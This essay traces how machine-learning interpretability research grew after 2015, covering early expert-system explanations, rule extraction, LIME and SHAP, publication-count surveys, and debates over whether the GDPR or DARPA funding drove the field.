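# What drove the rise of interpretability research after 2015: high-stakes uses, the GDPR and adversarial examples

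## Interpretability before 2015, and what counts as a driver

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. The word also refers to research that aims at this understanding. Explainable AI, or XAI, is a later label for research on making AI decisions understandable to their users, and it spread through a funding programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Interpretability was a small research area until about 2015, then became a regular topic at the main machine-learning conferences. Accounts of this growth usually credit European data-protection law, the discovery of adversarial examples, and the use of models in medicine, lending, sentencing and driving. Adversarial examples are inputs altered so slightly that a person may notice nothing, yet the model gets them wrong. How much credit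 each driver deserves depends partly on what researchers were doing before it appeared.

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A lender's model, for example, takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and outputs a score. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the records of past borrowers. If the function is a short weighted sum, anyone can see how many points it adds for income and subtracts for each missed payment. A neural network instead passes the inputs through layers of units, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Every operation is simple arithmetic and anyone with the file can inspect the weights, but there may be millions of them, and hardly any corresponds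 to something people have a word for. Because of the non-linear steps, the effect of one input also depends on the values of the others, so a missed payment doesn't change every applicant's score by the same amount.

### Printing the rules, then extracting them

The first programs that explained their advice did not have this problem, because their developers had written the reasoning down as rules. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised physicians on infections, chained together several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce one in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted at 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

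When MYCIN prompted the physician for a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, listing the conditions already established separately from those still open. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain to the goal that the rule served, while HOW moved down to the evidence for a condition. To support these commands, the program kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including the failures.

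These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that they reflected what the program had computed, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule in use. They were also shallow. MYCIN stored no record of the medical mechanism behind a rule, so a student could learn that the rule applied but not why it was true.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, traces the program's explanation feature to debugging. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At weekly meetings the group saw that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician, so they built a translator. A 1973 essay by Gorry on why clinicians would need reasons from such programs then persuaded them to make explanation a major focus. Almost ten years later they surveyed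 200 physicians, who ranked high-quality explanation as the top requirement for an acceptable system.

A neural network contains no explicit rules that people can read, so in the 1990s some researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Many of the early methods worked only on specially designed networks. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presented a more general method, which could check whether a proposed rule agreed with a network but could not search for a concise set of rules.

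In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a network with a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, without examining the network's internals. TREPAN replaces the labels in the training data with the network's own answers and grows the tree to match them. At each step it expands the branch with the most agreement still to gain, measured as the share of cases that reach the branch times the share of those on which the tree and network differ. Few real examples reach the deeper branches, so TREPAN generates artificial ones that satisfy the questions already asked and runs the network on them, which ensures that every split is based on at least 1,000 cases. The tree can contain at most 15 questions.

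On a heart-disease data set, the network got 84.5% of held-out cases right, TREPAN's tree got 81.8%, and a tree grown directly from the data with the standard C4.5 algorithm got 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik also measured fidelity, the percentage of held-out cases on which TREPAN's tree gave the same answer as the network. Fidelity was 94.1% on the heart-disease data. It was lowest, at 85.7%, on a task of recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence, where the tree gave a different answer from the network in about one case in seven.

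These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units and between 13 and 64 input features, most of which meant something to a specialist. An image network of 2013 took in about 150,000 pixel values. TREPAN could in principle have run on it, but a tree that splits on whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than some threshold would not help anyone understand the network. That is probably one reason the later wave took so little from the earlier one. Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped 12,412 papers that cite 289 core works on explanation. They found that rule extraction was still active but isolated, and that the new work on interpretable machine learning was poorly connected to expert systems and other older work. Research on rule extraction has continued since then, and *CORTEX* (2025), which presents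 another method for extracting rules and trees, lists TREPAN among its predecessors.

### Vision networks around 2014

In 2012 a deep convolutional network, a type that slides small filters across an image, won the ImageNet contest for classifying photographs. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, cite these figures and add that there was still "little insight" into how such models worked or why they did so well. They argued that without this insight, building better models came down to trial and error.

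Zeiler and Fergus's method runs the network's operations in reverse, from one chosen unit back to the pixels, to show which pattern excited that unit. When they applied it to the design that had won in 2012, they found that the first-layer filters covered middle frequencies poorly and that the second layer had visible artefacts. They shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and cut the step between filter positions from 4 pixels to 2, which improved classification, the field's own measure of success.

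Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, named only a handful of earlier attempts to visualise deep models, the first from 2009. Convolutional networks had become the usual choice for large-scale image recognition, so they thought it mattered what the networks had learned. Neither team justified its method by appealing to regulation, medical uses or the threat of attacks.

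### Four kinds of explanation

Most of the methods since then produce one of four things.

| Kind | What it is | Example: a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-box model | A model simple enough to read directly, such as a short rule list | "Refuse if the applicant has missed more than two payments and owes over half a year's income" is the entire model |
| Feature attribution | A score for each input feature, for how much it contributed to one output | Missed payments −30 points, income +12, age of account −2 |
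| Local surrogate model | A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one near a single input | For applicants much like this one, the network's score drops about 15 points per missed payment |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision | With one missed payment instead of three, the lender would have approved the loan |

Feature attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, computed for a model that is already trained, without changing it. A glass-box model is its own explanation and needs no second algorithm. The difference matters because a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, as TREPAN's trees sometimes were. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, criticizes review papers for universally failing to distinguish the two approaches. The two best-known post hoc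 algorithms are LIME, which fits local surrogates, and SHAP, which computes attributions.

The simplest attribution is a derivative. Write S(x) for the model's score on an input x, and x₀ for the applicant in question. The gradient

w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀

has one entry per feature, and close to x₀ the score behaves like the weighted sum wᵀx + b, where b is a constant. If the model is itself a weighted sum, say 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, the gradient is (2, −3) for everybody. In a network it varies from one applicant to the next.

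Simonyan and colleagues applied this to images. They took the derivative of the score for one class with respect to every pixel and, since a pixel has three colour values, kept the largest of the three magnitudes. The result, drawn as a heat map over the picture, is a saliency map. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but with the weights held fixed and the image as the variable. Earlier, in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had defined an explanation as the gradient of the predicted probability. They used it in drug discovery, where it picked out chemical groups that chemists already knew to be toxic. They kept the gradient's signs to show which features pushed the prediction up and which pushed it down.

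A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as contribution. Suppose an applicant's debts are so large that the score is already at its minimum. A little more or less debt then changes nothing, so the gradient for debt is close to zero, although debt caused the rejection. Baehrens and colleagues note that their vector is zero wherever the probability is flat. A saliency map is also valid only for one exact input, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

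### What an explanation is for

That last warning comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which mainly criticises how researchers used the word "interpretability". They wanted it for different purposes and seldom defined it. Some sought trust, which might mean confidence in a model's accuracy or merely feeling at ease with it. Others hoped to infer causes from a model trained only to find associations, or wanted assurance that it would work in new conditions. Still others wanted extra information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. In all these cases, Lipton found a gap between what training optimises, which is accuracy on known examples, and what people care about once the model is in use. A hiring model, for example, should be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but nobody has a formula for ethics that a computer could maximise.

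Lipton also disputed the common belief that linear models are readable and deep networks are not. A weighted sum over thousands of engineered features is unreadable too, and its weights can mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Post hoc explanations can mislead in a different way. Lipton describes a system that used a second model, trained on human players' explanations, to put a game-playing program's strategy into words. Its output could sound right without describing what the program was doing.

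*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in understandable terms to a human. It ties the need for interpretability to incompleteness, which means that nobody has managed to write some part of the goal into the problem. Uncertainty alone does not create this need. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. By contrast, a lender who wants a "fair" model usually cannot state fairness completely, and an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the formula left out.

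By the same reasoning, some systems need no explanation. They cite sorting letters by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Lives depend on collision avoidance, but long study and validation in use have earned it trust. So high stakes create a need for interpretability only where testing cannot settle whether the system is good enough.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed three levels of testing. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a measurable stand-in such as the size of a tree, and they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik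 had counted nodes and symbols as a stand-in for comprehensibility, which was "problematic to measure". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) finds that much research still goes into technical solutions and too little into what makes an explanation good.

### Three tests for a driver

A driver is an outside event, rule or need that changes what researchers study. Evidence of a driver can be found in the motives stated in papers, the resources it brought (money, data, meetings), and the design of the methods. A requirement is a design constraint if a method's formula, data or output format would be different without it.

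In the early work, funding and applications influenced the design of methods to very different degrees. MYCIN translated its rules into English because it was meant for medicine, since a programmer could have kept reading the LISP. TREPAN received money from the US Office of Naval Research, but Craven and Shavlik tested it on heart disease, DNA and congressional votes, and nothing in the algorithm is specific to naval use. Drug discovery in 2009 and image recognition in 2013 used nearly the same gradient formula. The main change for images was a step that reduces three colour values to one.

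Stated motive is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because an author can supply it in one sentence. Lipton (2017) took the title *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* from an imaginary researcher who insists that physicians demand interpretable models. Lipton observed that few of the people repeating this claim had asked physicians what they wanted. Machine-learning papers treated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in much the same way. They mentioned its supposed right to explanation, a disputed entitlement to be told why an automated decision was made, "glancingly" and through a single article written for their own community. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the need for rigour urgent because of the regulation, but none of their three levels of testing depends on it. Lipton had noted in 2016 that the regulation also suggested people should be able to contest automated decisions,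 and that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting them.

Resources such as funding and workshops are harder to fake. Abdul and colleagues attribute the surge of interest in explainable AI to DARPA's funding, and they list a run of new workshops at the main conferences from 2014 on. But sponsors and organisers often back a subject that is already rising, so it matters which came first. The strictest test is whether an event changed the methods researchers designed, but it can miss a real influence, because an event may bring hundreds of people into a field without changing the methods they build.

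## How fast the literature grew, and when

Counts of interpretability papers depend on the search terms used, and researchers settled on a vocabulary late. The term "explainable AI" dates from 2004 but attracted little attention before 2016. The two image papers of 2013, by Zeiler and Fergus and by Simonyan and colleagues, described their work as visualization, and neither has "explain" or "interpret" in its title. A search for today's terms therefore misses some early work and makes the later rise look steeper than it was. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recent authors have also wrongly absorbed the older field of interpretable models into "XAI", which can inflate counts made under that label.

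### Two collections of papers

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to get around the vocabulary problem by combining a keyword search with other methods. Jacovi first searched the Semantic Scholar database for papers with at least two of 20 terms, such as "interpretability", "feature attribution" and "saliency", in the title or abstract. This returned 3,101 papers, and 99 of a random sample of 100 were relevant. Reading lists compiled by other researchers added 766. Jacovi then picked 648 more by hand from the 2,000 works these papers cited most, and found another 709 by following references and citations until nothing new turned up. After 25 mistakes were removed, the collection held 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022.

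Jacovi warns that the collection still favours computer science, influential papers and papers that describe themselves in the expected terms. The collection grows from year to year, but computer science makes up so much of it that the total mostly follows that field. Without computer science, the biggest growth spurts came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Medical papers grew exponentially, with large jumps in the same three years. Since the method undercounts other fields, their growth is probably real, but I trust the exact years less because a small field can triple by going from four papers to twelve.

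Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted more narrowly. They searched paper titles at twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after excluding workshop papers, tutorials and anything that did not introduce, apply or test a method for explaining a model. Only 5 of the 361 date from 2014 and 3 from 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016, and markedly in 2018. NIPS (now NeurIPS) published the most, and its count jumped in 2018 and again in 2020.

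Nauta and colleagues suggest that the first years contain almost no papers because the topic was less popular or because authors did not yet use this terminology. They also state that their set as a whole does not show exponential growth, although the counts for two of the conferences, ACL and ICML, do. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) nevertheless cite the same data to claim that the number of papers at the twelve conferences "increased exponentially".

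Part of the rise reflects the growth of machine learning conferences as a whole. NIPS accepted about 400 papers in 2015 and about 1,900 in 2020, a little under five times as many. In the collection of Nauta and colleagues, the average rose from 4 papers a year in 2014 and 2015 to about 71 a year from 2016 to 2020, nearly eighteen times as many. Unless the title search missed most of the early work, interpretability's share of the conference programmes must have risen several times over. The 8 papers collected from all twelve conferences for 2014 and 2015 were well under 1% of those accepted, since NIPS alone accepted about 800 in those two years.

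### What a matching date can show

Surveys often explain the rise by pointing to an event from around the same time. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) name the GDPR as one factor behind the demand for explanations. Part of their evidence is a map of author keywords from papers in Scopus, a database of abstracts. Around 2016 the keywords shifted from topics such as pattern recognition towards human-centred ones, which they connect with the EU's new rules. Around 2018 the keywords shifted again, towards "explainable AI", which Chou and colleagues say "coincides" with the year the regulation took effect.

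The map covers only a small part of the field, because its search required both a word for explanation and a word for causes or counterfactuals. A bigger problem is that the 2018 shift is a change of label. DARPA had announced a programme called "explainable AI" in 2016, and the map would look much the same if researchers had simply adopted their funder's term. Other events were just as close in time to the growth.

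| Year | Growth in the counts | Events nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Spurt outside computer science (Jacovi); steady rise begins at conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | EU adopts the GDPR; DARPA announces its programme; LIME appears |
| 2017 | Conference papers keep rising | China publishes its national AI plan |
| 2018 | Spurt outside computer science; marked increase at conferences | GDPR takes effect |
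| 2020 | Jump at NeurIPS | COVID-19 pandemic begins |
| 2021 | Spurt outside computer science | European Commission proposes the AI Act |

With so many possible causes, almost any year of fast growth could be matched to one. European law alone could account for all three of Jacovi's spurts, in 2016, 2018 and 2021, since it had a milestone in each of those years.

Dates are more useful for ruling causes out than for establishing them. Papers for NeurIPS 2018 were due in mid-May, days before the GDPR took effect, so its entry into force cannot have caused that year's jump, though its adoption two years earlier could have. Doshi-Velez and Kim were already describing the volume of research as "rapidly growing" in February 2017, so China's plan, published that July, came too late to have started the rise.

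To show that an event caused growth, researchers it affected must be compared with researchers it did not. If the GDPR was the main driver, the rise should be steeper in Europe than in the United States, and steeper for models of loan applicants than for models of bird photographs. Yearly totals don't separate papers by region or application, so they cannot test this.

### The pandemic as a rival explanation

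Unlike most surveys, *A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research* (Malinverno, Barros and colleagues, 2023) fitted a statistical model to publication dates. Malinverno and colleagues collected 1,276 papers on explainability or causal analysis, published between January 2010 and early November 2022, from PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. About 260 appeared before March 2020, which they took as the start of the pandemic, and about 1,000 after it. Those totals alone are weak evidence that growth sped up during the pandemic, because steady exponential growth can also put most of the papers in the last few years.

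They therefore used a change-point model, which looks for a date where separate curves for the months before and after fit the data much better than a single curve. The break came in October 2020, about seven months after the outbreak. They estimated that it caused the literature to reach a given size about 25 months earlier than it otherwise would have. The ratio of explainability papers to biomedical AI papers in general also kept rising, so the growth was not just a by-product of more AI in medicine.

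Malinverno and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts for any sign of the pandemic. They found none in 1,137 papers, about 90% of the total. Another 101 papers used COVID-19 data, such as chest scans, and 37 (3%) gave the pandemic as a reason for the research. Malinverno and colleagues take these small numbers as support for their idea that the pandemic was a catalyst, because the surge did not consist of COVID-19 studies. But the numbers would also be small if the pandemic had no effect on interest in explanations. The 3% is a minimum, since some authors may have given their motives only in the introduction. Even so, it is hard to see the pandemic as a driver when most of the papers don't mention it in their titles or abstracts.

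The study calls the link to COVID-19 speculation and lists DARPA's funding and the European Commission's White Paper on AI among other possible causes. It notes that a causal claim would require comparing trends across many research topics. The change-point model can locate a bend in the curve but can't identify its cause. The researchers suggested COVID-19, which they had in mind when they chose the question.

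Half of the papers (642) applied or evaluated existing explanation methods, and only 17% introduced a new one, even counting adaptations of older ideas. So whatever caused the acceleration mainly brought more users to existing methods.

### Whom the researchers cite

Citations give some idea of whether researchers read the material that supposedly drove them. Jacovi tallied the legal papers that computer scientists cite in their work on explanation. One article, "Accountable Algorithms", accounts for 44.4% of those citations, and the next two account for 7.4% each. Jacovi found no other field in which computer scientists' citations were so concentrated.

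Each percentage matches a whole number out of 54, so computer scientists had probably cited law papers only 54 times in a collection of more than 5,000 papers, and 24 of those citations went to "Accountable Algorithms". That is very few citations for a field said to have grown in response to a law.

The table of law papers understates legal influence because Semantic Scholar, which assigns each paper to a field, put some relevant papers elsewhere. It filed Goodman and Flaxman's article on the GDPR and the "right to explanation" under mathematics. Among the mathematics papers cited by mathematical work on explanation, the article ranks third, with 1.0% of the citations, behind two classic statistical methods. Semantic Scholar also filed a reply to "Machine Bias", an investigation of software that predicts reoffending, under psychology. Even so, the legal influence seems to come from very few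 articles, which agrees with Lipton's complaint that machine-learning researchers knew the regulation through a single one.

The computer-science papers that computer scientists cite most are nearly all about methods, and none of the top ten is about regulation. LIME comes first with 1.4% of the citations, followed by SHAP with 1.0%, and the saliency maps paper by Simonyan and colleagues is tied for third.

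Medicine shows a similar imbalance. Medical papers on explanation cite computer-science papers on explanation far more often than the reverse, whereas computer scientists cite the psychology and mathematics of explanation more than those fields cite them. Methods therefore appear to have moved mostly from computer science into medicine. Medicine may still have influenced computer science in ways that citations don't record, such as through conversations with hospital staff.

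### Workshops, a symposium and a debate

ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held its first *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* in 2016. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* was among the papers. In the workshop's description, the organisers argued that accurate black boxes offer "little comfort to decision makers", who need models they can trust in "mission-critical applications". The workshop gave researchers who had been publishing in scattered places a yearly deadline and an audience. Since 2023 the subject has also had its own conference, the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence.

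The largest early gathering was probably the NIPS symposium in Long Beach on 7 December 2017. Its abstract, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes an "explosion of interest" that followed the predictive success of complex models. It gives better crime policy, more accurate models and safer self-driving cars as reasons for interpreting them. It does not mention the GDPR, which was due to take effect five months later. The organisers also launched a model-explanation challenge that day, which turned out to be about lending.

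The proceedings list 25 papers. Judging by the titles, about four concern medicine, fairness or auditing black boxes. Others deal with stress in plants, drilled holes in manufactured parts, the retina and the Amazon catalogue, and no title refers to law or regulation. Titles are a crude guide to motive, but the field does not seem to have been organised around high-stakes decisions.

The day ended with a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that it is not. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both Microsoft researchers and organisers of the symposium, argued that it is. The official entry, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), does not list the sides.

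According to someone who watched a recording, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what counts. Doctors prescribe drugs because trials show that they work, and people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana answered that people can find some faults only if they can read the model, citing a pneumonia model that had learned something misleading about asthma. LeCun conceded only that testing needs care.

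The drug analogy is strongest for models that have gone through something like a clinical trial, which few had in 2017. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and observe what happens to them. The usual test of a machine-learning model compares its predictions with old records that were not used to train it, so a faulty model can pass if those records are misleading.

One of the symposium's speakers called the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining" in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017). The speaker added that understanding AI systems would matter less if they never made mistakes, which is close to LeCun's position. Researchers still disagreed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews. The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho used the same comparison with drugs and called interpretability extremely useful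 but perhaps not necessary, while Melanie Mitchell called it one of the most important challenges for deep learning.

### How often anyone tests explanations on people

Another workshop at NIPS 2017, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, had the subtitle "Now what?". Its organisers wrote that the usefulness of the existing methods in practice "still needs to be demonstrated". If the people who receive explanations were driving the research, one would expect researchers to test the explanations on them.

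Nauta and colleagues examined the evidence in the 312 papers in their set that introduced a new method. A third of these papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative measure, and 22% included a study with human subjects. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, about 16 papers or 5% of the total, involved experts in the relevant field, such as doctors judging a medical explanation.

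A convincing example is weak evidence for an explanation, which may look right because it agrees with what the viewer already believes, whatever the model computed. If the explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation, and the viewer can't tell which by inspecting it. Many of the quantitative measures have the same weakness. The two properties that papers measured most often were how well an explanation reproduces the model's output and coherence, meaning how well it agrees with prior knowledge.

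There are reasonable arguments for leaving people out of evaluations, but they apply mostly to lay volunteers rating explanations and are a poor reason for not asking doctors whether a medical explanation helps them. Some researchers quoted by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match expectations, and so penalise methods that reflect the network more accurately. Studies with online workers are also hard to replicate. The 22% figure may be too low for the field as a whole, because the twelve conferences do not include the main venues for research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

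Quantitative testing became slightly more common between 2016 and 2020, and reliance on anecdotes declined. The share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%, although the GDPR took effect and DARPA's programme began during those years.

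## Methods that came from debugging, curiosity and worry about advanced AI

LIME and SHAP, the two explanation methods that computer scientists cite most, are among the minority that their inventors tested on people. LIME's test subjects were online workers and graduate students. The method addressed a problem that machine-learning researchers knew from their own work, which is that a model can do well on held-out data for a bad reason.

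### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out posts right, partly by relying on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to chance. A second version, trained on cleaned data, got 88.6% of the held-out posts and 69.0% of the web pages right, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on web pages.

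LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) shows which parts of an input a prediction depended on. It never looks inside the model, so it works on any classifier that someone can run repeatedly. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
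3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls. A copy at distance σ counts for 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance for only 0.02.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded probabilities, using no more than K parts. A statistical procedure called the Lasso picks the K parts, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights.

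In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate simple model, and πₓ is the closeness weighting. L is the weighted squared difference between the two models' outputs, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity for any g with more than K parts. Explaining one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 copies. Explaining one from Inception, a Google image network, took about ten minutes.

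The limit K exists because human readers cannot take in a sum over hundreds of words. Ribeiro and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring this. LIME also avoids the problem of near-zero gradients because it makes larger changes to the input.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's faithfulness on models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew in advance which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. It can still fail when no combination of parts captures what the model responds to, as with a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" because of a tint that covers every patch. LIME also uses randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues judged the method "fairly robust" to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of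 uncertainty that users should not overlook.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without any.

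| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group. The same students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so a few might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations, though probably not thirteen of them. The model's flaw was also easy to show, because snow is easy to name and occupies one region of the picture. LIME would be less help with a model that relied on, say, a photograph's overall contrast.

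Ribeiro and colleagues say they were motivated by trust, because people will not use a model they do not trust. They mention medical diagnosis and terrorism detection as cases where nobody should act on blind faith, and their first figure shows a doctor reading an explanation of a flu diagnosis. But their experiments used product reviews, newsgroup posts and photographs, and they listed medicine among possible future uses. They did not mention any legal duty to explain. Much of the paper is about debugging, including data leakage, where the training data contain a clue that will be missing in real use. In one case they cite, a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. An explanation would list the ID number first among the features behind a prediction, so a developer could see it.

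The money came from the US Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a research centre in a semiconductor-industry programme that DARPA co-sponsored. DARPA was therefore indirectly paying for work on explanation before it announced its own programme on the subject.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among features

LIME's users have to choose a distance measure, a value of σ and a limit K, and different choices can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement. Their acknowledgements thank Scott Lundberg, who worked at the same university and was developing a more principled way of choosing. Lundberg and Lee (2017) took that method from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group divides its joint earnings, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

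The Shapley value divides a team's winnings by asking how much each player adds on joining. Since this depends on who has already joined, it averages over every possible order. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. Suppose a lender's model scores the average applicant at 50, and one applicant with a high income and three missed payments gets 34. The calculation needs the model's expected score for every combination of known facts:

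| What is known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Missed payments only | 30 |
| Both | 34 |

If income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, a gain of 10. If it comes second, it raises the score from 30 to 34, a gain of 4. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, +7. Missed payments lower the score by 20 when they come first and by 26 when they come second, so their Shapley value is −23. The two values account for the whole difference between this applicant's score and the average score, since 50 + 7 − 23 = 34.

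For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. With two features, both weights are ½. The table doubles in length with each added feature and has over a billion rows for 30 features, so in practice SHAP usually relies on approximations.

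Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. *Local accuracy* means the values add up to the prediction. *Missingness* means an absent feature gets a value of zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the value assigned to it must not fall. Building on a 1985 proof from game theory, they show that only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

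The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. SHAP uses the expected prediction given the known features, and the quickest approximations estimate it as if the features were independent. If people with high incomes rarely miss payments, that estimate still includes predictions for high earners with missed payments, though few such applicants exist. Another definition would produce different numbers with the same three properties, so the values are unique only for a given definition of an unknown feature.

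Shapley values are also the solution to LIME's regression with a different weighting. LIME gives a copy less weight the more features it has lost. The Shapley version gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the features or nearly none, because these show most clearly what one feature does by itself or when added last. With 15 features, a copy that keeps one of them counts about 1,700 times as much as a copy that keeps seven. If the model is a weighted sum and its features are independent, no regression is needed, because a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. In the model 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, missed payments have a Shapley value of −6 for an applicant with two more than average, while their gradient is −3 for every applicant.

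Lundberg and Lee give three reasons for explaining predictions: trust, improving the model, and understanding the process being modelled. Their main complaint is the theoretical one that it was unclear how the many proposed methods related to one another or when to prefer one. A 2016 forerunner was titled *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, and the 2017 paper showed that six existing methods shared one form. Lenders later used the method, SHAP, to produce reasons for refused loans, but its formula is not specific to lending. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already applied the game theory behind it to individual classifications in 2010. In the collection that Jacovi compiled, mathematical work on explanation cites their article almost as often (0.8% of citations) as Goodman and Flaxman's article on the GDPR.

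### From pictures of neurons to reverse engineering

A third line of work depends on looking inside the network. It started with the image research of 2013. One of its techniques, the saliency map, later became popular in radiology and notorious for being fragile. Another, *feature visualisation*, searches for the image that most strongly activates one unit of a network. The program starts with a blank or random picture, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. Simonyan and colleagues did the same for whole classes, producing, for instance, a synthetic picture of a typical dalmatian as the network had learned it.

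In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a network. Olah began this work at Google and continued it at OpenAI, before he and Amodei left to help found Anthropic, the AI company Amodei now heads. The early work studied vision models, above all InceptionV1. The researchers found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, then worked out from the connections that the car neurons were activated by wheels below the car. They called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

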